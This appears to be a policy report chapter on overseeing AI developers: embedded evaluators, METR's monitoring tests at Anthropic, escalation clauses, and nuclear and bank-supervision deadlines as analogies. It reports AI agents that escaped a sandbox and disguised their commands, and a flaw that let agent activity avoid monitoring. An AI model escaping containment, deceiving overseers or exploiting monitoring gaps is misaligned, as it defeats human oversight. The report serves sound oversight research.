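Before an intervener can practise stopping a developer's agents, it has to know which agents are running. One way to find out is through an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who has employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, and usually a desk in its offices. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI, propose placing such evaluators in every leading AI company to study how it uses its own models. An outsider who tests a model over the internet before its release learns little about the agents that already write code and run experiments inside the company.

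### Access, continuity and reporting

The evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, such as the company's own risk assessors. They could attack the monitoring software to see whether it catches them, question the engineers who run it and read its incident logs. They could also check each source against the others. For example, the logs might show that staff closed every alert within an hour, and an engineer might explain that staff closed most alerts without reading them. If the evaluators asked for more, the developer would have to provide it or give a specific reason for refusing.

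Charnock and colleagues want this access to be continuous because a developer's systems change too fast for occasional visits. A resident team can check whether last month's repair still works and start investigating an incident without first negotiating a contract. METR and Redwood arrived at OpenAI nine days after the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and a resident team might have started that day. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and examiners at the largest banks work in a similar way.

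The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. It would also publish its own plan for acting on the recommendations. Quarterly reports are too slow for an attack that lasts three days, so urgent findings need a faster route.

Developers have reason to hesitate, because an embedded evaluator may overhear trade secrets and a court may demand her notes. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While the arrangement is voluntary, a company can avoid these risks by refusing evaluators. Having evaluators work on company laptops and limiting what they take home would reduce the danger of leaks, but Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of the legal and reputational risk.

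### METR's pilot at Anthropic

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the software that monitors the company's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. The evaluator found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. One could cause the software to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR described it as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another bug left some agents' work unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of METR finding it.

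The pilot is good evidence that access reveals problems that outsiders without it would miss. But one person examined part of one company's monitoring, so the results do not show how many flaws remained. The pilot also didn't test the controls that limit what agents can reach, and Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment that has tested them. Anthropic agreed to the visit as a one-off, and Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to invite evaluators when they expect good news. METR later included findings from the pilot in a broader report, which leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission.

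Anthropic was also free to ignore the findings. METR's public report describes no formal procedure for escalating a vulnerability that the company declined to fix.

### Arrangements in place by December 2026

Anthropic moved from a pilot to a standing arrangement on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can request limited redactions of material such as customer data and some model architecture details. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Others, such as the biosafety group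 SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

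These terms are tighter than Anthropic's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that on-call staff had let a dangerous test continue, and no record of the decision existed, OpenAI could keep the story out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could still disclose that OpenAI had declined.

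Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits* reports that evaluators can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and cannot read its internal messaging channels. Pravda.ru is a weak source, but it also reports OpenAI's reply that evaluators may ask to speak with other employees, which implies that an approved list exists.

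None of these accounts mentions a right to stop a test or a procedure for taking a concern to a regulator.

### Knowledge without authority

An evaluator with standing access can learn some of the operating details that officials lacked in the cases described earlier, such as which agents are running, which passwords they hold, what the monitoring software misses and who can switch the agents off. At OpenAI, she might have connected the May sightings with the June alert and questioned the restart on 7 July. She could also have written a condition for restarting that fitted the system.

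She might have missed all this, as OpenAI's own staff did with at least as much access. An evaluator's advantage is that looking for such problems is her whole job and she has no product to finish. But six people can read only a small part of what thousands of agents produce.

Studying a system also doesn't teach someone to run it. Under the proposal by Charnock and colleagues, evaluators would test safeguards, read records and question staff, but would not practise shutting agents down or restarting them. They might then know enough to tell the company's engineers what to suspend and to check that they have done it, but they would not be prepared to take over operations themselves.

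Even an evaluator who was certain that a restart was dangerous could only try to persuade someone with the authority to prevent it. European officials have that authority in some cases, but their conflict-of-interest checks might stop them from appointing her as an expert if she had recently worked inside a developer.

### Four places to send a warning

Charnock and colleagues compare four arrangements for a serious finding:

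| Where the warning goes | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed route beyond the developer's ordinary procedures | Easy for a developer to accept, with no new governance duties | The finding may never reach senior managers, and the evaluator has nowhere to go if the response is inadequate |
| A named senior employee responsible for safety | Somebody must answer for the response, and the finding leaves the team under assessment | That person may play down bad news or lack the power to impose a costly repair |
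| The board or another independent oversight body | Offers a second chance if managers fail, and reaches people who can compel them | Works only if the body is independent and has real authority, and if the contract defines which concerns qualify |
| A government body | Officials may be able to investigate or order a repair when the company disputes the finding | Raises the developer's legal and reputational risks, so fewer developers may volunteer |

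They recommend using these routes in sequence. A named senior employee would receive every finding, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As embedded assessments mature, evaluators would also take particularly serious concerns to government if the company's governance had failed to address them. Evaluators would also keep any legal right to act as whistleblowers.

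Delaying the government route is a reasonable way to get developers to participate, but it lets the company make the final decision during the years when evaluators have the least experience and little legal support. An oversight body can also share management's interest in releasing a model on time.

Charnock and colleagues do not examine which concerns should trigger escalation, and they set no deadlines for the people who receive a warning. A safety chief could keep a concern under review for months without formally rejecting it. Unless the evaluator works at the developer continuously, she may not learn until her next visit that nobody has acted.

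### What happens under the White House accord if the board does nothing

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord that also relies on company boards. National Law Review describes its four layers: a company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the reported problems.

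Suppose an auditor reports that a company's agents can escape its monitoring, and the committee takes no action. The accord has no penalty for this and no agency to supervise compliance. It neither requires anyone to publish the auditor's report nor specifies what the committee must do about a serious finding. The auditor could go public only if her contract or whistleblower law allowed it. Her report would at least make it harder for the directors to claim afterwards that nobody had told them.

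The Cato Institute notes that, outside the accord, the FTC might punish a company for breaking a public promise. But the agency would first have to learn what the board had ignored, and then show that the company's controls were not "robust", the accord's only description of them. This would probably take far longer than an attack. Cato also points out that the accord does not limit what the government may do, and asks whether officials might use export controls again. A board's failure to act could therefore lead to no intervention, or to one as unpredictable as the order against Anthropic in June.

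### A supervisor with authority to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to turn the evaluator into a supervisor by adding independent funding and the power to stop certain actions. Developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so no company would pay its own supervisor. A concern would go from a named senior person to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop those actions would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss her.

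Her power would cover a short published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, which is a closed test environment.

This list might not have covered OpenAI's restart on 7 July, because the company intended to keep the agents inside a sandbox. A better entry would be "restarting agents that have already escaped once". The gap shows that such a list is hard to write in advance, even for people who have studied the incident.

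The proposal needs no new law because the power would come from a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that New York's banks once accepted examination by their own clearing house, which could expel them. But an AI developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country, so the researchers regard the contract as a step towards legislation. To protect the first company that signs, the stops on training and release would take effect only after a set number of developers had joined.

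They also list rules that the contract would still need. A supervisor could impose a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend, and the developer would have a fast appeal. The supervisor would also have to record her decisions not to act, and someone else would review them. This is a useful check because a decision to wait may otherwise leave no record. However, the independent body does not exist yet, and the proposal does not specify how long each step should take. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

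### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two figures for every new generation of models. Time to build is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents the team decided in advance.

Suppose a developer builds a new model every 60 days, and one team needs 90 days to review each model. The team starts its second review 30 days late and its third 60 days late. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such unfinished work "review debt". It matters because the developer may be building its next model with one that nobody has finished checking.

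The figures do not measure safety, since a longer review is not necessarily a better one. They would also be easy to manipulate, for example by starting the building clock late. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the supervisor to run both clocks, and the developer to state in advance which checks it must complete before its next major step. Under a binding contract, the developer could not take that step until it had finished those checks.

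A rule that the wait lasts until the evaluators complete their review differs from the fixed wait of 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive has suggested, which would end on schedule even if the evaluators had learned nothing. But under a completion rule, somebody must judge when the review is complete, and a slow or overcautious team could delay a safe model.

### Closeness and dependence

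Evaluators who want to keep their access have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the companies will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Independent funding alone would not remove this pressure, which the unpaid investigators at OpenAI also felt.

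California's expert panel recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise. It also suggested considering whether state officials should assign evaluators to companies. Assignment would most directly reduce the pressure to please the company, because an evaluator would no longer need the company to choose her again. It would work only if she had a legal right of access, because otherwise the company could still make her job difficult. Cato prefers to let developers choose their auditors without government licensing, which it expects to be more flexible, but this would also let a developer avoid an auditor who had criticised it.

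Licensing could exclude the worst auditors, but officials would need enough expertise to recognise them. Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed. Both remedies have drawbacks while so few people can do this work. Rotation also removes people just as they have learned how a company's systems operate. A team of six could limit the loss by replacing one member every four months. Nobody would stay longer than two years, and five experienced people would always remain. Colleagues who work elsewhere could review the team's findings for signs that it had become too trusting.

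### An illustrative escalation clause

The clause below is hypothetical. Its order of recipients follows Charnock and colleagues, but the deadlines are invented.

1. The evaluator reports a serious concern in writing to the developer's head of safety as soon as she identifies it. A concern is serious if an agent has left its assigned environment, gained access that nobody gave it or escaped monitoring. She may add other dangers if she explains why they are equally serious.
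2. The head of safety has 24 hours to repair the problem or pause the activity. If he does neither, the evaluator informs the board's safety committee.
3. The committee has another 48 hours to secure a repair or a pause. If it fails to do so, she sends her findings to a public authority named in the contract.
4. She may skip a step if serious harm could occur before the next deadline.
5. Nobody may restart a paused activity until she confirms in writing that the repair works. The committee may overrule her, but must first send its reasons to the public authority.
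6. If she decides not to escalate a serious concern, she records her reasons. A colleague who does not work at the developer reviews them within a week.
7. The developer may not end her access while a concern is unresolved.

Suppose this clause had applied at OpenAI and an evaluator had reported the compromised server at noon on 5 July. The head of safety would have had until noon on 6 July and the committee until noon on 8 July. OpenAI would probably have met the first deadline anyway, because it had already taken the server offline. Point 5 would have mattered more, since the tests could not have resumed on 7 July without the evaluator's confirmation or a written committee decision to overrule her.

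She would still have needed to recognise that repairing the server was not enough. If OpenAI had restarted the tests in breach of the contract, she could have gone to court or warned an American authority, though that authority had no dedicated power to stop the tests.

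## Nuclear reactors: a fixed time to repair a safety system or shut down

American nuclear power plants work under the kind of deadline that the AI proposals lack. If a required safety system stops working, the plant's operator must repair it within a stated time or shut the reactor down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, approves these times in advance as part of each licence, so no official has to make a decision when a system fails.

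The licence contains "limiting conditions for operation" (LCOs), the lowest levels of equipment performance that safe operation requires. Under the federal rule 10 CFR 50.36, reproduced in eCFR's *Technical specifications*, a company whose reactor doesn't meet one of these conditions must shut it down or follow the remedial steps that the licence permits. NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2021), a template for one common type of reactor, sets a deadline for each remedial step, called a "completion time". Individual plants may have different deadlines.

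### A broken diesel generator, hour by hour

A reactor needs electricity even after it shuts down, because the fuel keeps producing heat and pumps have to carry it away. A typical plant can get this electricity from two connections to the outside grid and two emergency diesel generators. Suppose the operator finds at 9 a.m. on a Monday that one generator won't start.

| Deadline | What the operator must have done |
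|---|---|
| Monday, 10 a.m. | Checked the grid connections, and then again at least every eight hours |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Established that the other generator doesn't share the fault, or started it to show that it works |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Repaired the generator |
| Thursday, 3 p.m., if there is still no repair | Stopped the nuclear chain reaction |
| Thursday, 9 p.m. | Cooled the reactor below about 350°F (177°C) |

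If engineers repair the generator on Thursday afternoon, the operator may call off the rest of the shutdown.

Further failures shorten the time. If the second generator fails at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the operator has two hours to get one of them working. If a grid connection also fails at 10 a.m., three of the four sources are out, and the template allows no repair time. A general fallback rule, LCO 3.0.3, then applies. The operator must begin the shutdown within one hour, stop the chain reaction within seven, cool the reactor below 350°F within 13 and bring it to 200°F (93°C) or less within 37. The last deadline falls at 11 p.m. on Wednesday.

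LCO 3.0.3 also covers failures for which the specifications give no remedial step. Drafters cannot list every combination of faults, so the rule makes shutdown the default for any they left out. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act would give officials no power over an event that is not on its list.

The NRC template allows more time where other equipment can still do the job:

| What is out of service | Time to restore it |
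|---|---|
| One of two emergency cooling systems | 72 hours |
| One of the pressurised tanks that inject cooling water | 24 hours, or 72 if only the water's boron content is wrong |
| The main tank of emergency cooling water | 1 hour, or 8 if only its temperature or boron content is wrong |
| The containment building around the reactor | 1 hour |
| So much emergency cooling that less than one full system's flow remains | None; LCO 3.0.3 applies at once |

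The template also requires a plant to limit the total time it spends in an unbroken series of faults. Otherwise, a plant could repair one system just as another fails, starting a new deadline each time, and run indefinitely without ever having all its systems in order.

### Why the clock doesn't wait for proof of danger

In the generator example, the reactor is in no immediate danger on Monday morning, because the grid is supplying power and the other generator works. But one more failure could leave it without a backup. The NRC explained in a 1980 letter that the specifications preserve the "single failure criterion", which requires a plant to be able to cope with an accident even if one safety component fails. The specifications therefore require action within a set time once the spare is lost, even if nothing else has failed.

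Under this rule, the NRC doesn't have to show that an accident is likely. The company has to restore the safeguard to keep the reactor running past the deadline, even if it argues that an accident is unlikely.

The clock normally starts when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant doesn't meet a condition, so somebody has to notice the fault first. Whether a damaged component still counts as working is a matter of judgement, and NRC's *Operability Guidance* describes a process for deciding. Scheduled tests help reveal hidden faults. The template suggests starting each diesel generator every 31 days, so a generator that breaks the day after a test could stay broken for about a month before the three-day clock starts.

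Each reactor also has safety limits on quantities such as coolant pressure. Exceeding one means that the barriers holding in the radioactive material may be at risk. The operator must then shut down and cannot restart until the NRC authorises it, whereas after an ordinary repair under an LCO, the operator can continue without the NRC's authorisation.

### How engineers set and extend the times

The early repair times were based "primarily on engineering judgment", according to NRC's *Item B-61*. Studies published in 1979 found that testing, maintenance and permitted outages accounted for 30% to 80% of the time that emergency cooling systems were unavailable. The safety checks themselves caused some of this downtime, because technicians had to take equipment out of service to test it.

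A short deadline can also be dangerous. Shutting down disturbs the plant and may interrupt the normal supply of water that removes its heat, while part of the emergency cooling is broken. An NRC analysis compared this risk with the risk of continuing to run, using records of 39 losses of this water supply in 66 reactor-years, or about 0.6 per reactor per year. If engineers need only a few more hours to finish a repair, keeping the reactor running may be safer.

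Plant owners have used similar calculations to seek longer times. In 2006 the NRC published a model application for extending the repair time for one containment spray system, which cools the containment building after an accident, from 72 hours to seven days. B&WOG, a group of owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors, argued for allowing seven days to repair two other systems. It expected the longer time to make repairs more flexible and improve cooling during shutdowns, when a reactor also needs this equipment. The owners also save money when a reactor keeps running, so the NRC has reason to check their figures.

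Some plants may now calculate an extension case by case. Under a risk-informed completion time, the operator estimates how much the broken equipment raises the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. The permitted time is:

*permitted time = allowed extra probability of core damage ÷ extra probability per year*

Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed allows an extra probability of 1 in 100,000. If a broken generator adds 1 in 5,000 per year, that limit allows a twentieth of a year for repairs, or about 18 days instead of three.

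Suppose a pump then fails on the tenth day and raises the added risk to 1 in 1,000 per year. The plant has used a little over half its allowance, and at the new rate the rest would last about 40 hours. Operators must redo the calculation within 12 hours of an unexpected change, or within the ordinary repair time if that is shorter. The NRC template caps the total time at 30 days, whatever the result.

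This adjusts a deadline to the danger without leaving the choice to an official under pressure. But if the model behind the calculation leaves out a way for the plant to fail, the result can be a precise extension that is too long.

The rules leave room for judgement in two other places. Under section 50.54(x) of the regulations on eCFR, a company may depart from its plant's licence in an emergency if it must act immediately to protect the public and sees no adequate way to do so within the rules. A senior licensed operator must approve the departure. A company about to miss a repair deadline can also ask the NRC not to enforce it for a short time, but it must give its reasons before the deadline passes.

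### Who shuts the reactor down, and who watches

The company's own licensed operators, not NRC staff, carry out every step of a shutdown. The agency doesn't need to order the shutdown, because the licence already requires it.

The NRC keeps resident inspectors at the plants. These government employees have offices on site and may enter the plant, read its records and watch its staff work. An inspector normally stays at one site for no more than seven years, to limit the risk of growing too close to the company. The inspectors' access resembles that of the embedded evaluators at AI companies, but the inspectors work for an agency that can order a shutdown.

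For a plant whose performance is declining, the NRC has a separate set of responses called the Action Matrix. It belongs to the Reactor Oversight Process, which began in April 2000. Inspectors' findings and the plant's own performance figures receive a colour, from green through white and yellow to red, according to their importance for safety. The colours together place the plant in one of five columns:

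| Column | Typical NRC response |
|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Routine inspection |
| 2. Regulatory response | An added inspection of the cause and the repair |
| 3. Degraded performance | A broader inspection and closer attention from senior regional officials |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degradation | An in-depth inspection across the plant, with possible orders |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

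A single red finding can move a plant straight to the fourth column. The matrix makes the NRC's response more predictable, but officials still have to find the problem and agree on its colour, which can take months. The matrix therefore helps when a plant's safety declines slowly, but is of little use in an emergency.

The NRC introduced the process after criticism of its earlier approach. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?* (Lochbaum, 2013) cites a 1997 report by Congress's auditors that faulted the agency for not getting known problems fixed promptly and for having too little guidance on when problems justified a shutdown. Lochbaum, then head of nuclear safety at an advocacy group, argued that both faults persisted 16 years later.

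### Davis-Besse: a requested date and an order never sent

In early 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes, called nozzles, that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water could escape through the hole. In August the NRC asked plants at high risk of similar cracking to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could wait.

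FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the reactor shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff considered this too late and in November 2001 drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. FirstEnergy then offered to stop on 16 February, run the reactor at a lower temperature until then and keep its backup safety equipment available. The NRC accepted and never issued the order.

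On 5 March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity in the lid beside it. Boric acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten through 6.63 inches (17 cm) of steel over an area of 20 to 30 square inches. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the workers found the cavity by chance, and only a thin stainless steel lining was still holding back the reactor's pressure, a job it was not designed to do.

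The NRC then acted quickly. FirstEnergy reported the cavity between 6 and 10 March, according to a letter from the NRC (2002), and on 13 March the agency made its own approval a condition of restarting. The plant stayed shut for two years.

The negotiated delay was 47 days. The corrosion had been developing for years, so shutting down on the original date of 31 December would not have prevented it, but would have ended the danger of a rupture sooner. The staff who drafted the order were worried about cracked nozzles and did not know about the cavity.

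Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary, which includes the lid and its nozzles, and required a shutdown within hours if the operator found any. That deadline never took effect because nobody had identified the leak. According to the NRC's brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry had judged in 1993 that serious corrosion of the lid was unlikely because staff would notice a leaking nozzle first, and the NRC had agreed.

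During refuelling in 2000, plant staff showed the NRC's resident inspector a photograph of rust and boric acid on the reactor lid, but the agency did not follow it up. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) faulted the company for not giving safety problems proper attention, and the NRC for failing to bring together what it already knew about the plant. Similarly, managers at OpenAI didn't connect the June alert with the other warnings.

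In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency independently, concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The inspector general also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, although the legal standard is reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected this criticism and defended the decision, saying staff had made it on safety grounds. The agency was more receptive to its own task force. NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* reports that senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations.

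The staff also relied on FirstEnergy for much of their information. In 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the delay, and agreed to pay $28 million. This partly excuses the officials, who might have decided differently had they known the facts. It also shows how a regulator can lose a negotiation with a company that knows more about the machine and has a financial reason to keep it running.

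Nuclear Information and Resource Service's *Davis-Besse*, a 2003 statement by an antinuclear group, treats the abandoned order as a missed opportunity. The weakness began earlier, because the 31 December deadline was only a request. Davis-Besse could keep running past that date unless the NRC made a further, difficult decision to stop it, whereas a reactor with a broken diesel generator must shut down unless the company repairs the generator.

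### What these clocks rely on and AI lacks

A 72-hour repair time makes sense for a diesel generator partly because the plant has another one. It is the wrong rule for a developer whose only screening software fails, as in the earlier example, because no second system is monitoring the agents. The closer nuclear comparison is the loss of all emergency cooling, for which LCO 3.0.3 requires the operator to begin shutting down within an hour.

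An AI developer could justify more time for repairs by running two independent monitors, but two monitors built on the same model might miss the same things. Nuclear operators have the same problem with generators, so they get a day to check whether the second generator shares the first one's fault.

Engineers also know what condition they want the reactor to reach. Choosing that condition took analysis because a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, and an industry group proposed letting some shutdowns end with the reactor hot instead of cold (TSTF, 2009). Nobody has worked out an equivalent for AI agents. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a way of halting "in a safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely specify what that state is. Pausing an agent halfway through changing a hospital's database, for example, could leave the records unusable.

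Repair times also depend on records of how often equipment fails. Nuclear analysts could count 39 losses of a water supply. AI developers have no comparable public count of how often an unmonitored agent causes serious harm, and even if they had one, figures from last year's model might not apply to this year's. Without such figures, a developer could not credibly calculate that 18 days without screening is acceptable. The first AI repair times would have to rest on engineering judgement, as the early nuclear ones did, and there would be little basis for extending them.

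It is also harder to tell whether an AI safeguard is working. A test can show whether a diesel generator reaches the required voltage in time. Anthropic's monitoring software was running, but METR's evaluator found that it missed some agents' work. Unlike a generator, AI agents can also act deceptively, and some of OpenAI's disguised the commands they ran.

Time limits for repairs at nuclear reactors come from a safety analysis that each company must submit before it receives a licence. The analysis describes the plant's equipment and what happens if parts of it fail, so the rule contains much of the knowledge needed for a shutdown years before anyone applies it. AI developers write safety frameworks, but American law does not require a regulator to approve them or turn them into operating limits.

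## Bank supervision: mandatory triggers since 1991 and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

In 1991, Congress created a system called prompt corrective action, which requires American bank supervisors to restrict a bank more severely as its capital shrinks and eventually close it. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The system combines a threshold trigger with deadlines. The financial crisis tested it severely, as more than 300 banks failed between 2007 and 2010.

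### Why Congress limited forbearance

Deposit insurance lets a bank keep operating after its capital has gone, because insured depositors will get their money back from a federal fund and have little reason to withdraw it. The owners have nothing more to lose, which makes risky loans attractive. They keep the profit if a loan succeeds, and the fund pays if it fails. Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, calls this "gambling for resurrection" in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026).

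Many savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, were in this position in the 1980s, and supervisors often let them stay open. An official who closes a bank has to face its owners and borrowers immediately, while the cost of waiting falls later on the insurance fund.

Supervisors once had a better excuse for forbearance. In the nineteenth century, the federal bank regulator could close a bank that broke the law but had few milder powers. Closure was too harsh for a small breach and could deprive a town of credit, so the regulator often let breaches pass. Congress later added milder powers, as Tarullo recounts. From 1966 supervisors could order a bank to stop unsafe practices and could remove its officials, and from 1978 they could impose fines.

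Supervisors still held back, preferring to work informally with bankers. Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that in about half of the cases, supervision had neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the cause of the problem. In testimony on the same work, GAO judged that supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases, and reported that banks were more likely to improve after the strongest measures. Supervisors may have saved those measures for banks that were easier to rescue, so the comparison doesn't prove that the measures caused the improvement, but it doesn't support the informal approach either.

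GAO proposed "tripwires" that would require regulators to act when a bank engaged in specific unsafe practices. Congress instead tied mandatory action mainly to capital. It also told regulators to set numerical standards for loan quality and earnings, which could have exposed trouble sooner. In 1994, however, it let them decide how and when to use that power, and they rarely used it.

### Five categories, with deadlines for both sides

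Supervisors compare a bank's capital with its assets in several ways. The leverage ratio divides "tier 1" capital, mostly the owners' equity, by all the bank's assets. Risk-based ratios give safer assets less weight, so a government bond counts for less than a business loan. One risk-based ratio also counts some weaker forms of capital, such as certain long-term debts. The bank's category depends on its worst result on any of these ratios.

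GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the ratios that applied during the financial crisis. A 2013 rule has since raised some of them.

| Category | Total capital to risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital to risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | Main mandatory consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
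| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% | Must write and carry out a plan to restore its capital, with limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% | Supervisors must add at least one stronger measure, such as a forced share sale or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | Supervisors must generally close the bank within 90 days |

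An undercapitalised bank normally has 45 days to submit its plan, and its supervisor normally has 60 days to accept or reject it. These deadlines bind the supervisor as well as the bank, unlike most deadlines in Europe's AI rules.

When a bank falls into the lowest capital category, the supervisor has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who sells or winds up the bank, or a conservator, who runs it for a time. The receiver is normally the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which manages the insurance fund. The supervisor may do something else only if it records why this would work better and the FDIC agrees. It must then review that decision every 90 days.

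If the bank's capital is still critically low after roughly a year, the supervisor must appoint a receiver. The only exception is for a bank that has positive net worth, is following its plan, and shows improving earnings and a falling share of bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify that such a bank is viable.

An official therefore cannot defeat this backstop just by deciding to wait.

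### One bank's way down

Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets and $60 million in tier 1 capital, all of it tangible equity, and loses money on property loans every quarter. For simplicity, the table uses only the leverage ratio and treats year-end assets as average assets.

| End of | Loss in the quarter | Capital left | Assets | Ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | None | $60 million | $1,000 million | 6.0% | Well capitalised |
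| March | $15 million | $45 million | $985 million | 4.6% | Adequately capitalised |
| June | $10 million | $35 million | $975 million | 3.6% | Undercapitalised |
| September | $8 million | $27 million | $967 million | 2.8% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| December | $9 million | $18 million | $958 million | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalised |

The bank's category changes when its quarterly report is due, about a month after the quarter ends. Its capital plan is therefore due in mid-September. If the supervisor allows no exception, a receiver takes over by 30 April, ten months after the June figures first put the bank below the threshold.

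Congress set the last threshold above zero so that a bank would close while it still had capital and the insurance fund would lose nothing. This bank has $18 million of capital when it closes, but that figure depends on the value the bank gives its own loans. In the crisis, the median loss to the fund from banks that failed after dropping through these capital categories was 27.7% of their assets, which would be about $265 million for this bank.

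### What the triggers did in the 2008 crisis

GAO followed American banks from January 2006 to September 2010. In that time 569 fell into one of the three lowest categories:

| What had happened by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved with little or no loss to the fund | 46 |
| Open and no longer in either group | 30 |

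All 270 failures cost the fund money. Another 25 banks failed without first entering the three lowest categories, and their median loss was 29.1% of assets, close to the 27.7% for the 270. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were one to three percentage points lower where the triggers had applied, but the difference could have been due to chance.

This comparison probably understates the value of the triggers, because it covers only banks that failed. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds, and some may have survived because of it. Still, Congress wanted to prevent losses from the vast majority of failures, and the triggers did not do that.

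The process was also too slow. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters. Of the 270 that entered the process, 108 skipped the first step, including 39 that went straight to the lowest category. These banks had little time to carry out a plan.

Other figures gave much earlier warning. At the start of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property made up 1.3% of assets at the banks that later failed, twice the share at healthy banks. A year later, the share was 4.5% at the banks that later failed and 1.3% at healthy banks. GAO also cites an earlier study of banks in the 1980s, which found that most banks at significant risk of failure would not have counted as undercapitalised under the 1991 rules. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) recommends an early warning ratio based on bad assets.

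Supervisors usually identified troubled banks before they failed. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a supervisor's watch list within the two years before failure. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action, formal or informal, until their last 180 days. That share fell to about 22% later in the crisis as supervisors acted sooner.

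The Federal Reserve disputed GAO's finding that enforcement was inconsistent, and the FDIC said the unusual period had heavily influenced the results. The regulators' own inspectors general concluded that supervisors had applied the capital triggers properly, but that the reliance on capital and the speed of the downturn limited the triggers' effect (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011). Supervisors mostly obeyed the mandatory rule once it applied, but many delayed while they still had a choice, as their predecessors had in the 1980s.

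The rule still had practical benefits. State officials told to close a local bank often face heavy pressure to spare it, and the federal requirement gave them a reason to refuse and a procedure to follow. Regulators also valued having the rule to fall back on when a bank contested another order.

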